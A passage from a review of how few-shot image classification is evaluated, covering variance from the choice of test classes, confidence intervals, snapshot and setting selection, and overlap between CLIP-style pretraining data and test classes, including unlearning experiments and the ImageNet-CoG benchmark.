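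The tests on new images of the training classes are better evidence, because the subject and the trained networks stay the same. On all four modified benchmarks, the methods rank in the same order on the training classes as on shoes, but several rank differently on the test classes. On miniImageNet and tieredImageNet, two methods that begin by training an ordinary classifier beat all four of these methods on the test classes, but neither beats the best of the four on the training classes.

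Training choices can have the same effect. Training ProtoNet on tasks with more classes than the test tasks, as Snell and colleagues did, raised its accuracy on miniImageNet's test classes and lowered it on the training classes. A benchmark of unseen classes is the right one for choosing a method to use on unseen classes, but it can mislead someone building a handwriting reader for new writers of a familiar alphabet.

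### Drawing the test classes again

In their central experiment, Setlur and colleagues tested one trained ProtoNet and one trained ridge network on 120 ImageNet classes that were new to both. One network was 0.5 points more accurate over all 120 classes, and the researchers treated this as the true gap. They then drew 20 of the 120 classes at random, as if making a new test set for miniImageNet, and compared the two networks on 20,000 tasks from those classes. They repeated the draw 100 times.

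In 15 of the 100 draws, the less accurate network scored higher, sometimes by more than half a point. In 25 others, the better network scored higher by more than one point, which overstates the gap by more than 0.5 points. A researcher with a single test set of twenty classes would therefore have had a 40% chance of choosing the wrong network or reporting more than twice the true difference.

They repeated the experiment with other pools, gaps and numbers of classes. The networks in the first three rows were trained on miniImageNet, and the others were trained on tieredImageNet or on 64 of its training classes chosen at random.

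| Training classes | Test classes per draw | Pool of classes | True gap (points) | Order reversed | Gap overstated by over 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20 | 120 | 0.5 | 15% | 25% |
| 64 | 20 | 552 | 0.5 | 20% | 24% |
| 64 | 20 | 552 | 1.0 | 10% | 12% |
| 64 | 20 | 552 | 0.5 | 20% | 23% |
| 64 | 160 | 552 | 0.5 | 0% | 7% |
| 351 | 20 | 552 | 0.5 | 9% | 15% |
| 351 | 160 | 552 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% |

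Each percentage comes from only 100 draws, so the 15% in the top row could well be anywhere from 9% to 23%. Setlur and colleagues say that a larger pool makes comparisons less reliable, but the rise from 15% to 20% is too small to show this. The benefit of using 160 test classes is much clearer, since the order never reversed. A true gap of one point was still reversed in one draw out of ten, and several papers that Setlur and colleagues cite report improvements of less than one point.

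Ordinary image classification is far less prone to this problem, because the classes are fixed and a large test set averages out most of the luck in choosing images. In one comparison, two ordinary classifiers differed by 0.5 points on unused photographs of miniImageNet's training classes. When they were tested on random subsets of 6,400 photographs, 100 per class, their order reversed in 3% of draws, and the gap was overstated by more than 0.5 points in 1%.

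Testing on more tasks doesn't help, because they all come from the same twenty classes. Each draw in the experiment already had 20,000 tasks, more than the 15,504 possible sets of five classes. If a method confuses two of the twenty classes, they will appear together in one task out of 19, no matter how many tasks the researcher runs. With 160 test classes, the same pair would appear together in one task out of 1,272, so confusing them would hardly affect the average.

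The 160 classes in these draws were sampled at random, whereas tieredImageNet's official 160 all come from eight broad categories. A method that suits one of those categories benefits on many classes at once. The official test set is therefore probably less reliable than the table suggests. FC100 has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because its twenty test classes make up four superclasses. One remedy is to repeat a comparison over several splits. In an experiment on text, *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) recovered the reference ranking in 56% of runs with twenty splits and in 24% with one.

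### What a confidence interval leaves out

A few-shot score depends on which tasks the program draws, which images the test classes contain and which classes the benchmark's designer chose. If these three sources of variation are roughly independent, the variance of the average accuracy is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar A)\approx\frac{s^2}{T}+v_{\text{images}}+v_{\text{classes}},$$

where s is again the standard deviation between tasks and T the number of tasks. The usual interval covers only the s²/T term, which is also the only one that shrinks as T grows. With s at ten points, the interval is ±0.80 for 600 tasks and ±0.14 for 20,000.

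The choice of classes matters much more. When Setlur and colleagues drew sets of twenty classes 100 times, ProtoNet's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.49 points, which corresponds to an interval of about ±4.9. They report its accuracy on miniImageNet as 76.22% ± 0.14, an interval about 35 times narrower.

The gap between two methods varies less than either method's accuracy, because the same classes tend to be hard for both. The rates of reversal and overstatement in the main experiment are roughly consistent with a standard deviation of 0.6 points in the gap. If the ridge network's accuracy varied as much as ProtoNet's, the correlation between the two accuracies across draws must have been about 0.97. Testing both methods on the same classes therefore removes most of the variation, but the remaining standard deviation is still larger than a true gap of half a point.

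Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, examined the variation that comes from the choice of images. The usual sampler reuses images across tasks, so its confidence interval covers only repeats of the test with the same images. To account for different images, they drew tasks without reusing any image until the images ran out. On DTD, a collection of textures with 840 test images, a logistic regression on CLIP's features scored 79.59% ± 0.52 with reuse and 84.00% ± 4.50 without. Without reuse, the intervals are on average 3.8 times as wide, although the paper's sentence giving this figure reverses the comparison.

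The ±4.50 probably overstates the uncertainty from images. A 5-way 5-shot task with fifteen queries per class uses 100 images, so 840 images allow only eight tasks without reuse, and an average over eight tasks is noisy. Averaging over 600 overlapping tasks makes better use of the same photographs. On Quickdraw, which has 7.7 million test drawings, the sampler without reuse could draw far more than 600 tasks, and its interval was narrower than the usual one.

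Their method also leaves out most of the variation from the choice of classes, because it reuses classes, though not images. DTD has only seven test classes, so any two 5-way tasks share at least three of them.

Lafargue and colleagues recommend paired tests, which compare two methods on the same tasks. If A and B are the methods' accuracies on a task, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=\operatorname{Var}(A)+\operatorname{Var}(B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

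On a collection of traffic signs, the accuracies of one pair of methods had a correlation of 0.675. If their variances were equal, pairing would narrow the interval for their difference by 43%. Of 135 comparisons across nine datasets without image reuse, 57 were conclusive using separate intervals and 94 using paired tests. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* used paired tests over 6,000 tasks with today's pretrained models and found that elaborate adaptation methods often had a negligible practical advantage over plain fine-tuning.

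In one case, the paired test reversed a significant result. On traffic signs, fine-tuning a network called DINO beat a nearest-class-mean classifier on CLIP's features under the usual procedure but lost to it in the paired test. Lafargue and colleagues conclude that the dataset happened to favour one method. A simpler explanation may be that the two samplers drew different kinds of task. Without image reuse, the reported accuracies on traffic signs fell by 6 to 9 points, far more than the confidence intervals would explain. The sampler without reuse drops a class once its images run out, so later tasks contain only the signs with the most images.

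Two studies from November 2026 estimate the variation from images and from support sets separately. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026) identifies events such as shaking or watering from the signals of an optical fibre. Its test set of 720 images contributes a standard error of 0.65 points, which rises to 0.78 when variation between support sets is included. For object detection, Islam (2026) found in *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* that intervals covering both sources were twice as wide as those covering only the test images, so the labelled examples mattered more there. The choice of classes adds no uncertainty for a fibre monitor with a fixed list of events, but it does for a claim about unseen classes in general. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, this uncertainty was far larger than the uncertainty from drawing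 tasks.

Small test sets cause a similar problem in evaluations of current vision-language models. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) reports that drawing a different random subset from the same pool can noticeably change models' accuracy and ranking.

### Choosing a snapshot on the validation classes

The random choice of classes also affects training. A training program saves many snapshots of the network, and researchers usually keep the one with the highest accuracy on the validation classes. This works well if the snapshots that do best on the validation classes also do best on the test classes.

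Setlur and colleagues found that the agreement is often weak, especially on CIFAR-FS and FC100. They measured it with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of snapshots in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in opposite orders. For a ProtoNet trained on miniImageNet, the correlation after the 30th of 60 epochs was about −0.12, so the two rankings put only 44% of pairs in the same order. Accuracy had begun to fall on the test classes but not on the validation classes.

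Late snapshots can be nearly equal in accuracy, so the loss in points is more informative than their order. On FC100, choosing a snapshot by validation accuracy instead of test accuracy lowered test accuracy by 0.7 points for ProtoNet, 0.9 for first-order MAML, 1.1 for the SVM method and 1.2 for the ridge method. The best snapshots of different methods often differed by less than 1.5 points, so an unlucky choice of snapshot could change the ranking of methods.

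They also tried choosing the snapshot with the highest accuracy on new images of the training classes. The table gives the resulting percent accuracy on the test classes.

| Snapshot chosen by accuracy on | ProtoNet, tieredImageNet | SVM, CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| Training classes (new images) | 80.45 | 80.49 |
| Validation classes | 80.05 | 82.65 |
| Test classes | 80.45 | 82.79 |

Choosing the snapshot on the training classes lost no accuracy for ProtoNet on tieredImageNet, but lost 2.3 points for the SVM method on CIFAR-FS. The bottom row uses the snapshot that does best on these test classes. Part of its lead may be luck, and it may do worse on other classes, so the row is not a fair target for either rule.

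Pretrained models have shifted the problem from choosing snapshots to choosing settings such as learning rates. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability*, the best learning rate for the backbone varied by a factor of 25 across ten 1-shot tasks from the satellite collection EuroSAT. On a single task, accuracy ranged from around 20% to more than 60% depending on the settings. A user with one image per class has no spare images for choosing settings. Averaging the predictions from several settings avoids the choice. On EuroSAT, this scored 70.72%, while individual settings scored between 42.48% and 71.01%.

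Researchers, however, often use more labelled data than the "few shots" suggest. *LAMP* (2026) adapts CLIP-style models by combining predictions from several layers. In 4-shot tests on EuroSAT, it improved on its baseline by 5.3 and 6.7 points with two backbones, with settings chosen on 540 validation images per class. With one validation image per class, the same search almost always returned the baseline. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports that researchers even tuned the settings of several earlier methods on the ImageNet test set. According to a review in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026), leading ways of adapting CLIP beat a simple linear classifier only when researchers tuned them for each task on a large validation set.

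The choice of settings may matter less for simple methods on strong models. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) chose a simple classifier's settings using datasets other than the one under test. Accuracy did not change with one large encoder and fell by half a point with a combination of two.

### Judging a single task

A benchmark average is useful for a photo-tagging service with thousands of users, where a few bad results are tolerable. But a hospital that wants to recognise one rare disease needs to know how well its own classifier works, and its only labelled images may be the support set. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk, 2023) tested whether those images are enough to estimate accuracy on a single task.

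They compared four standard ways to estimate accuracy on 5-way 5-shot tasks, which have 25 labelled images. The best was five-fold cross-validation, which divides the images into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. For ProtoNet on miniImageNet, its estimate differed from the accuracy measured on a large query set by 9.0 points on average. The average difference was 16.6 points for holding out some images once, 16.1 for testing on one image at a time, and 26.5 for bootstrapping, which draws a new support set at random with repeats and tests on the images left out.

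Testing on one image at a time gave an estimate of 51.7% for ProtoNet's accuracy when the true figure was 66.1%, although the method usually works well with larger datasets. This is probably because removing an image leaves its class with four examples while the others have five, so every test image belongs to the class with the fewest examples. The estimate for MAML was 17.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing.

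Shimabucoro and colleagues write that every combination of method and estimate has at least an even chance of being wrong by more than ten points. That claim is probably too strong for ProtoNet with cross-validation, given its average error of 9.0 points. Much of that error is unavoidable with only 25 images. At a true accuracy of 66%, chance alone would move the score by about 7.6 points on average.

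The benchmark average might be a better estimate than cross-validation. If the published interval for ProtoNet comes from the usual 600 tasks, the method's accuracy varies between tasks with a standard deviation of about 8.4 points. Using the average as the estimate for every task would then give an error of about seven points, which is smaller than the error from cross-validation. But this works only when the new task resembles those in the benchmark, and the hospital can't check that from 25 images.

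Choosing a method for each task only requires estimates that put the methods in the right order. But the rankings from the support set had an average correlation of at most about 0.4 with the true rankings. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of using one method for every task with choosing among five methods for each task. The middle row uses whichever of the four estimates worked best on each dataset.

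| How the method is chosen | CIFAR-FS | miniImageNet | Meta-Album |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method for all tasks | 72.06 | 66.12 | 59.36 |
| Per task, from the support set | 73.44 | 64.34 | 58.62 |
| Per task, from the query labels | 80.11 | 71.40 | 63.53 |

Choosing a method with the query labels shows how much a perfect choice could gain, although some of that gain is luck on the query images. In the 2023 results, choosing from the support set does better than the single method with the highest benchmark average on CIFAR-FS, but worse on the other two datasets. The journal version, by Shimabucoro, Chavhan and colleagues (2024), draws the more optimistic conclusion that existing methods provide enough information to choose a learner for each task.

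## Pretrained models that have already met the test classes

In a classic few-shot benchmark, researchers can ensure that the test classes are new because they choose every image the backbone trains on and can delete matching classes, as Sbai and colleagues did for CUB. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for CLIP, because the company has never published its 400 million training pairs. Those pairs came from the web, as did most of the photographs in standard test sets. When CLIP is given five labelled images of a bird species, it may already have been trained on hundreds of captioned pictures of that species.

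### Four kinds of overlap

Pretraining data can overlap with a test set in several ways. A search that finds one kind of overlap can easily miss the others.

| What the pretraining data contains | Example | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The same image | An ImageNet validation photograph that is also in LAION, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images | Search for nearly identical feature vectors |
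| The same labelled class | "Electric guitar", a test class in miniImageNet and one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes | Match the class names |
| The same concept under another name | A butterfly called *Danaus plexippus* in one dataset and "monarch" in another | Compare the names' text embeddings, the vectors a text encoder gives them |
| A close relative | "Riding elephant", an action in a video dataset, and "Indian elephant" in ImageNet | Compare text embeddings, then check the pictures |

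Text embeddings can't reliably separate the last two cases, because synonyms and merely related names can both have high similarity.

### Copies of the test images

Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched seven popular datasets for shared images. They turned each image into a vector with CLIP's image encoder and compared the vectors by cosine similarity. They counted a pair as identical at 0.98 or above and as nearly identical between 0.95 and 0.98. LAION contained copies or near copies of 1.8% of the test images in Flickr30k, 4.6% of those in ImageNet and COCO, and 10.7% of those in OpenImages.

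These figures are probably too low. In a trial with 5,000 photographs, the 0.95 threshold caught every unaltered copy but only 16% of the copies that the researchers had cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise changed. They chose a strict threshold so that different photographs of similar scenes would rarely count as copies.

Ramos and colleagues measured the effect of these copies by testing a CLIP model trained on LAION, giving it only the names of the ImageNet classes. It correctly classified 67.7% of the 2,281 validation images with a near copy in LAION and 53.5% of the rest. They take this as strong evidence that the model benefits from having seen the images. But photographs that circulate widely on the web may also be easier to classify, for instance because they show one object clearly. Exact copies gave a smaller advantage than near copies (60.2% accuracy on 271 images), which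 is hard to explain by memory alone. Testing a model that never trained on LAION would show how easy these images are.

Whatever the reason, the effect on the benchmark is small. Leaving out all 2,281 images lowers accuracy from 54.2% to 53.5%.

Shared images can even reduce a score. ImageNet's training set contains identical copies of 789 of its validation images, but 778 of those copies have a different label from the validation image. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies only 30% of the 789 correctly, compared with 80% of the whole validation set, presumably because it has learned the training label.

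Ramos and colleagues did not run a few-shot test, but similar arithmetic should apply. If accuracy rises by 14 points on 5% of the query images, average accuracy rises by only 0.7 points. Pretraining on a test class could have a far larger effect, since it can help with every query image of that class.

### Matching classes by name and by meaning

Finding shared classes is harder than finding shared images because it requires deciding when two labels mean the same thing. Braccaioli and colleagues compared ImageNet's 1,000 classes with those of Meta-Album, the collection of small datasets they trained their transformer on. They lowercased all the names, removed underscores and apostrophes, and looked for exact matches. They then compared the remaining names by their CLIP text embeddings and counted a cosine similarity above 0.83 as an overlap.

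More than half of the classes in Meta-Album's datasets of large animals matched ImageNet classes by at least one of the two tests. The datasets of human actions and satellite images also overlapped considerably with ImageNet.

The 0.83 threshold makes the exact counts doubtful. For each dataset, Braccaioli and colleagues found the similarity that only a tenth of the scores exceeded, then used the median of these values as the threshold for all datasets. About a tenth of the scores in a typical dataset will therefore pass, even if none of the remaining names has a real equivalent in ImageNet. The method can still show that one dataset overlaps more than another. They also left three subjects out of the similarity check. One was small animals, whose Latin names the text encoder handled poorly, although the same concept is most likely to appear under another name in that subject.

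The overlap between ImageNet's classes and the test classes matched some of the differences in accuracy. On subjects that the Meta-Album version had not trained on, the version trained on ImageNet did better than the Meta-Album version on large animals and human actions. It did worse on satellite images, even though many of their class names matched ImageNet's. ImageNet's photographs of such places are mostly taken from the ground and look very different from satellite images, so the shared names are of limited use.

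The ImageNet version also did better on manufacturing, which Braccaioli and colleagues attribute to its larger number of images. When they used the larger edition of Meta-Album, accuracy on the three manufacturing datasets rose by 9 to 26 points. An advantage for the ImageNet version therefore doesn't by itself show that class overlap helped.

Replacing the ImageNet-trained backbone with CLIP's image encoder did not change the comparison much. CLIP's training data probably includes many of the test classes too, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of this overlap.

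### What CLIP can do with names alone

A more direct way to find out whether a model knows the test classes is to give it their names and no labelled images. Ferragu, Chagniot and Coyette (2024) did this with 5-way tasks in *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification*. On miniImageNet, CLIP matched 99.38% of the query images to the right name. Without names, it scored 75.05% with one labelled image per class and 96.65% with five. Adding one labelled image per class to the names lowered accuracy to at most 97.63%. A method that can use class names hardly needs the support set on this benchmark.

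CLIP's developers had searched their training data for copies of test images. They found no overlap with ImageNet that significantly affected accuracy, but found a 5% overlap with CIFAR-100 that improved it. Ferragu and colleagues saw no clear relation between potential overlap and how well CLIP did against other methods on 12 datasets, but their overlap labels come largely from that search. miniImageNet is clean by this standard, yet CLIP recognises its test classes almost perfectly, so a search for copies can't establish that a class is new.

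A low score from class names alone doesn't show that a model hasn't met the classes, because the names may be uninformative. In tasks drawn from Omniglot, where a class might have a name like "Tagalog character 1", CLIP scored 6.5% from names and 69.0% from labelled images. On fungi, which have scientific names, it scored 23.2% from names and 59.4% from labelled images.

### Earlier evidence from video

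Video researchers raised the problem before CLIP existed. In few-shot activity detection, a system gets a few example clips of an activity and must find where that activity starts and ends in a long video. Most systems begin with a network pretrained to classify activities that may include the test activities. A common defence, borrowed from object detection, was that the task remained few-shot because the pretraining labels didn't include locations.

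Xu, Sun and colleagues (2020) tested this defence in *Revisiting Few-shot Activity Detection with Class Similarity Control*. They split the activities in three video datasets at random in several ways, so that the overlap between the test activities and the pretraining classes varied. Detection was worse when the pretraining data did not include the test activities, and they concluded that the usual results were "grossly overestimated". They recommended keeping the test classes out of pretraining.

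This design keeps the pretrained network the same, so the amount of pretraining data can't explain the drop. But the test activities differ between splits, and some are harder to detect than others. Using several random splits reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at Few-Shot Video Classification*, found similar overlap between ImageNet and Kinetics, a collection of action videos. Both include elephants, and Kinetics has "playing drums" as a test class while ImageNet has "drum". Accuracy dropped considerably for every method when they trained without ImageNet pretraining.

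That result can't be attributed to overlap alone, because without ImageNet the network also loses more than a million images and has only 6,400 training videos to learn from. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the benchmark had too little training data and built a larger one for training from scratch. Removing only the ImageNet classes related to the test actions would have been a better test of overlap.

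### Making CLIP forget a dataset

Removing classes from CLIP's training data would require the data and the means to retrain the model. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) instead tried to remove what the trained model had learned about those classes. They call the usual test of CLIP "partially transductive", meaning that CLIP was already trained on the test classes. The term is unrelated to transductive testing.

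Their technique, called selective synaptic dampening, shrinks the weights that matter much more for the target classes than for others. It uses a "forget set" of images from the target dataset and a "retain set" from several other datasets. The importance of a weight to either set is the average squared gradient of the classification loss with respect to that weight. If F_i^f and F_i^r are the importance of weight θ_i to the forget and retain sets, the new weight is

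$$\theta_i'=\begin{cases}\min\!\left(\lambda\,\dfrac{F_i^{r}}{F_i^{f}},\,1\right)\theta_i & \text{if } F_i^{f}>\alpha F_i^{r},\\[6pt]\theta_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

α determines which weights shrink, and λ determines by how much. In an invented example with α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that is 50 times as important to the forget set as to the retain set shrinks to 2% of its value, while one that is 8 times as important stays the same.

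Kravets and colleagues did this separately for seven datasets of dogs, cars, flowers, aircraft, birds, human actions and the mixed objects in Caltech101. They then tested 13 existing methods with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 labelled images per class. Each test used all the classes in a dataset at once, usually 100 to 200, so random guessing would score about 1%.

Most of the methods keep CLIP's weights fixed and learn a small number of extra ones. CoOp, for example, replaces the words "a photo of a" before each class name with learned vectors. CLIP-LoRA adds small trainable matrices inside the network, and TaskRes learns a correction to the text vector of each class. Kravets and colleagues added their own method, SEPRES, which combines SEP, an existing prompt-learning method, with corrections like those of TaskRes.

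To check the removal, they also trained small CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet, one on all the classes and the others without the dogs, the birds or the vehicles. If unlearning works, removing dogs from the full model should give the same results as never training on dogs.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The results for the 13 methods and SEPRES are averages over the five numbers of labelled images.

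| | Original CLIP | CLIP after unlearning | Small CLIP, never trained on the classes | Small CLIP after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names only | 62.3 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Average of 13 methods | 70.6 | 12.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| SEPRES | 75.4 | 56.4 | 15.7 | 25.3 |

Kravets and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 55% for the 13 methods. They mean percentage points, as shown by their example of CoOp falling from 71.4% to 15.3%. In their full results, the average drop is 57.9 points for the 13 methods and 55.2 points with SEPRES included, so the published figure seems to include SEPRES. In relative terms, the 13 methods lost 82% of their accuracy.

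Most of this loss comes from a lower starting point. The original CLIP scores 62.3% using class names alone. One labelled image per class raises the average of the 13 methods to 65.1%, and sixteen raise it to 76.2%. After unlearning, the starting point is 3.5%, and the average rises to 6.4% with one image and 20.1% with sixteen. Sixteen images per class add about 14 points in the usual test and 17 after unlearning, so the usual scores are high mainly because CLIP could already recognise the classes.

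### What else the unlearning removed

Shrinking weights may damage more than the knowledge of the target classes, which would make any few-shot method look worse. To check for this, Kravets and colleagues tested the altered models on five datasets that they had not used for forgetting or retaining, covering food, satellite images, textures, scenes and plant diseases. Accuracy fell by 0.6% to 2.8% on average, depending on which dataset they had unlearned. With three other unlearning techniques, accuracy fell by 10% to 36% in a similar comparison.

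This control shows that CLIP still works overall, but it is weaker evidence about knowledge close to the target classes. None of the five datasets is about animals or vehicles, so if unlearning dogs also damaged features useful for recognizing wolves or cats, the control could easily miss it. The usual version of the measure also gives less weight to the check datasets most similar to the target. Other weightings gave similar totals, and Kravets and colleagues chose this one because some loss on related classes is a natural result of forgetting. But learning a new dog breed from five images requires general animal features.

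The small CLIP models provide a better control. For the 13 methods, average accuracy is almost the same whether the model unlearned the classes or never trained on them. The methods also rank similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.87. This supports the idea that unlearning a class is similar to never training on it, but the small models are weak, and nearly all the scores are so low that there is little room for a difference.

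SEPRES is an exception. It scores 25.3% after unlearning but only 15.7% when the classes were absent from training. With sixteen images per bird class, the figures are 56.4% and 28.6%. Unlearning must therefore leave some information about the classes that SEPRES can recover. With class names alone, however, the unlearned models do worse than models that never trained on the classes. Unlearning seems to remove too much of the connection between names and pictures and too little of the image encoder's information about the classes.

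The results on Caltech101 also suggest that the text encoder is damaged. With sixteen images per class, six of the methods, including CoOp, CLIP-LoRA and SEP, score between 17.3% and 18.2% after unlearning, compared with about 96% with the original CLIP. Doubling the images per class from eight to sixteen barely raises their accuracy. The same six also score similarly on flowers (48% to 50%) and on human actions (16% to 18%).

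These methods probably reach the same limit because the damaged text encoder gives many class names almost the same vector. The methods are so different that they would be unlikely to share a limit just because each was bad at learning new classes. TaskRes and SEPRES can avoid the problem of near-identical vectors because they learn a separate correction for each class, and on Caltech101 they reach 59.8% and 94.8%. If this explanation is right, part of the 55-point drop comes from damage that would not affect a genuinely new class. The name of a newly discovered disease would still get its own vector, even if CLIP's training data included no pictures of the disease.

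The benchmark doesn't include a nearest-class-mean classifier, which ignores the text encoder and could help settle the question. If its accuracy changed little after unlearning, that would mean the image encoder still separates the classes.

### Whether the order of methods changes

The 13 existing methods rank in nearly the same order before and after unlearning, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. SEP leads in both tests, and CLIP-LoRA, PromptSRC and TCP take the next three places. Kravets and colleagues point out a few changes, such as PromptSRC overtaking CLIP-LoRA, but those two differ by only 0.3 points before unlearning and 0.9 after it. The usual benchmark would therefore have been a good guide to choosing among these 13 methods for the new one.

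The gaps between methods change much more than their order. SEPRES leads SEP by 0.2 points in the usual test, by 35 points after unlearning, and by 4.4 points in the small models that never trained on the classes. SEPRES therefore seems better at learning new classes, but the 35-point lead probably overstates its advantage.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the strength of the unlearning. The researchers repeated the experiment with stronger settings, which removed up to 25%, 50% and 90% of CLIP's general knowledge. At the 25% level, most methods lost a third to a half of their remaining accuracy, but TaskRes rose from 9.4% to 12.6%. TaskRes ranks twelfth of the 13 methods with the original CLIP, ninth after the mildest unlearning and first at the 25% level. A benchmark that relies on unlearning therefore needs to fix and report its strength, just as other benchmarks fix the class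 split.

### New to fine-tuning but not to pretraining

Much of the work on adapting CLIP uses a different test, the base-to-novel protocol. It divides the classes of a dataset into two halves, called "base" and "novel". The method learns from a few labelled images of each base class, usually sixteen. It then has to classify other images of the base classes and, separately, images of the novel classes. Papers usually combine the two accuracies, B and N, in a harmonic mean:

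$$H=\frac{2BN}{B+N}.$$

The harmonic mean penalises a large gap between base-class and novel-class accuracy. A method with 70% on both gets 70%, while one with 90% on the base classes and 50% on the novel classes gets 64.3%.

PERL and ToolFG, both from 2026, still use this protocol. Its terms can mislead readers who know the older few-shot literature. Unlike in a ProtoNet paper, the "novel" classes are new only in the sense that they were left out of fine-tuning, and the classifier gets their names but no labelled images of them.

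Accuracy on novel classes therefore mainly measures whether fine-tuning has preserved what CLIP learned in pretraining. Methods that adapt too closely to the base classes tend to lose accuracy on the novel ones. A method that changed nothing would keep CLIP's original accuracy on the novel classes. CLIP's original accuracy averages 62.3% over all the classes of the seven datasets that Kravets and colleagues used.

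This is still useful to measure. A shop might fine-tune CLIP on the products it has labelled photographs of, then use the same model for the rest of its catalogue. It would want to know whether fine-tuning had made the model less accurate on those other products. But the protocol can't show how well the model would learn a product unlike anything in its pretraining data.

### Does the overlap matter?

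Hu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, argue that whether overlap between pretraining and test classes is a problem depends on what the benchmark is for. They agree that it is a problem when the benchmark is meant to test whether a method can learn from one set of classes how to learn others, but see none when it is meant to test how quickly someone can build a classifier from a few labels, because the labels are still few.

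They also argue that avoiding all overlap is impractical because it would require a carefully designed split of very large datasets, and that researchers have long accepted some overlap. For example, Meta-Dataset's birds, aircraft and COCO objects share classes with ImageNet, and people test ImageNet-trained networks on all three.

Their own results show how much pretraining can contribute. They trained ProtoNet on miniImageNet with a small vision transformer, and its accuracy on 5-way 5-shot tasks was 49.1% starting from random weights and 98.0% starting from DINO, a pretrained network. DINO had learned from ImageNet's images without labels, so it had already seen pictures of every test class.

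Hu and colleagues doubt that this overlap explains much of the gain. They point out that a CLIP model, which they say was trained on a different collection, YFCC, reached 98.1%. This suggests that the backbone doesn't need to have seen the ImageNet photographs themselves. But the model may still have seen the test classes, because a collection of about a hundred million captioned photographs will contain most everyday objects.

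Another comparison in their results suggests that overlap did contribute. A ProtoNet trained from scratch with a ResNet-18 scored 73.7% on miniImageNet and 70.2% on CIFAR-FS, a gap of 3.5 points. With DINO's features and no further training, the scores were 97.0% and 79.8%, a gap of about 17 points. Pretraining on ImageNet helped far more on miniImageNet, which is made from ImageNet. Overlap may account for only part of the difference, though, because DINO learned from much larger pictures and may be poorly suited to the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-FS.

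Pretraining also changed which method scored higher. Without it, MetaOptNet scored 80.0% on miniImageNet and 85.0% on CIFAR-FS, well above the ProtoNet trained from scratch, although the two used different ResNets. When both started from DINO, ProtoNet scored 0.2 points higher on miniImageNet and 8.4 points higher on CIFAR-FS. This reversal could come from class overlap or from better features. Hu and colleagues concluded that earlier comparisons of such methods might need to be repeated with stronger backbones.

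Hu and colleagues draw a sound distinction, but they don't discuss a limit of their second purpose. A benchmark with class overlap predicts how well someone can build a classifier only if pretraining covered that person's classes about as well as it covered the test classes. This is a fair assumption for an app that sorts holiday photographs, but Kravets and colleagues give emerging diseases and new types of AI-generated harmful content as cases where it fails.

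Overlap can also interfere directly with measuring what a model learns from a few labels. When CLIP scores 99% from class names alone, labelled images can raise its accuracy by at most one percentage point. This is less of a problem for DINO, which can't use class names and needs at least one labelled image of each class to classify images.

The common protocols therefore answer different questions.

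| Protocol | Has pretraining covered the test classes? | Labelled images of the test classes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class split with no outside data | No | A few | How well does learning from some classes carry over to others? |
| Pretrained model on standard test sets | Probably | A few | How good a classifier can someone build from a few labels for classes the model may already know? |
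| Base-to-novel | Probably | None | Does fine-tuning on some classes preserve accuracy on the rest? |
| Pretraining without the test classes | No | A few | How well do features from large-scale pretraining work for classes that are really new? |
| Unlearning the test classes | Yes, but unlearning removes part of the knowledge | A few | Roughly the same question, with some unintended damage to the model |

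Hu and colleagues recommend letting researchers choose their pretraining data freely if they report it clearly, and comparing few-shot methods on the same pretrained model. When the data is public, readers would then be able to judge how much it overlaps with the test classes. Pretraining without the test classes is also practical with public data, for example by training a backbone on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes and using other ImageNet-21K classes as unseen concepts.

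## Five ImageNet test sets at growing distance in meaning

ImageNet-CoG (for "concept generalization") takes models trained on ImageNet-1K, the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, and tests them on five sets of 1,000 other classes. Each set is further in meaning from the training classes than the one before. Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (2020), and the version they published in 2021 compares 31 models. Many networks trained on ImageNet-1K are free to download, so a researcher only has to train a final classifier.

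### Which classes qualify

The test classes come from the 2011 release of ImageNet-21K, which has 14.2 million images in 21,841 classes. Sariyildiz and colleagues first removed the 1,000 training classes and every broader category that contains one, such as "cat", which contains the training class "tiger cat". They also removed every class with fewer than 782 images, the minimum in ImageNet-1K, and every class under "person", because earlier research had found some of those labels offensive or unsuitable. Where one remaining class contained another, they kept only the narrower one, since a photograph could otherwise fit both labels. Finally, they removed by hand 70 offensive or vague classes, such as "orphan", which in ImageNet means a young animal without a mother.

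This left 5,146 classes. The rules exclude broader categories that contain a training class but not narrower categories within one, so the pool may include varieties of things the models trained on.

### Lin similarity and the five levels

To order these classes, Sariyildiz and colleagues used Lin similarity, which compares how much two classes share with how specific each one is. Let p(c) be the share of all the classes in the WordNet hierarchy that fall under c, counting c itself. The information content of c is IC(c) = −log p(c), which is zero at the root and grows as categories become narrower. If a is the most specific category that contains both classes, then

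$$\text{sim}(c_1,c_2)=\frac{2\,IC(a)}{IC(c_1)+IC(c_2)}.$$

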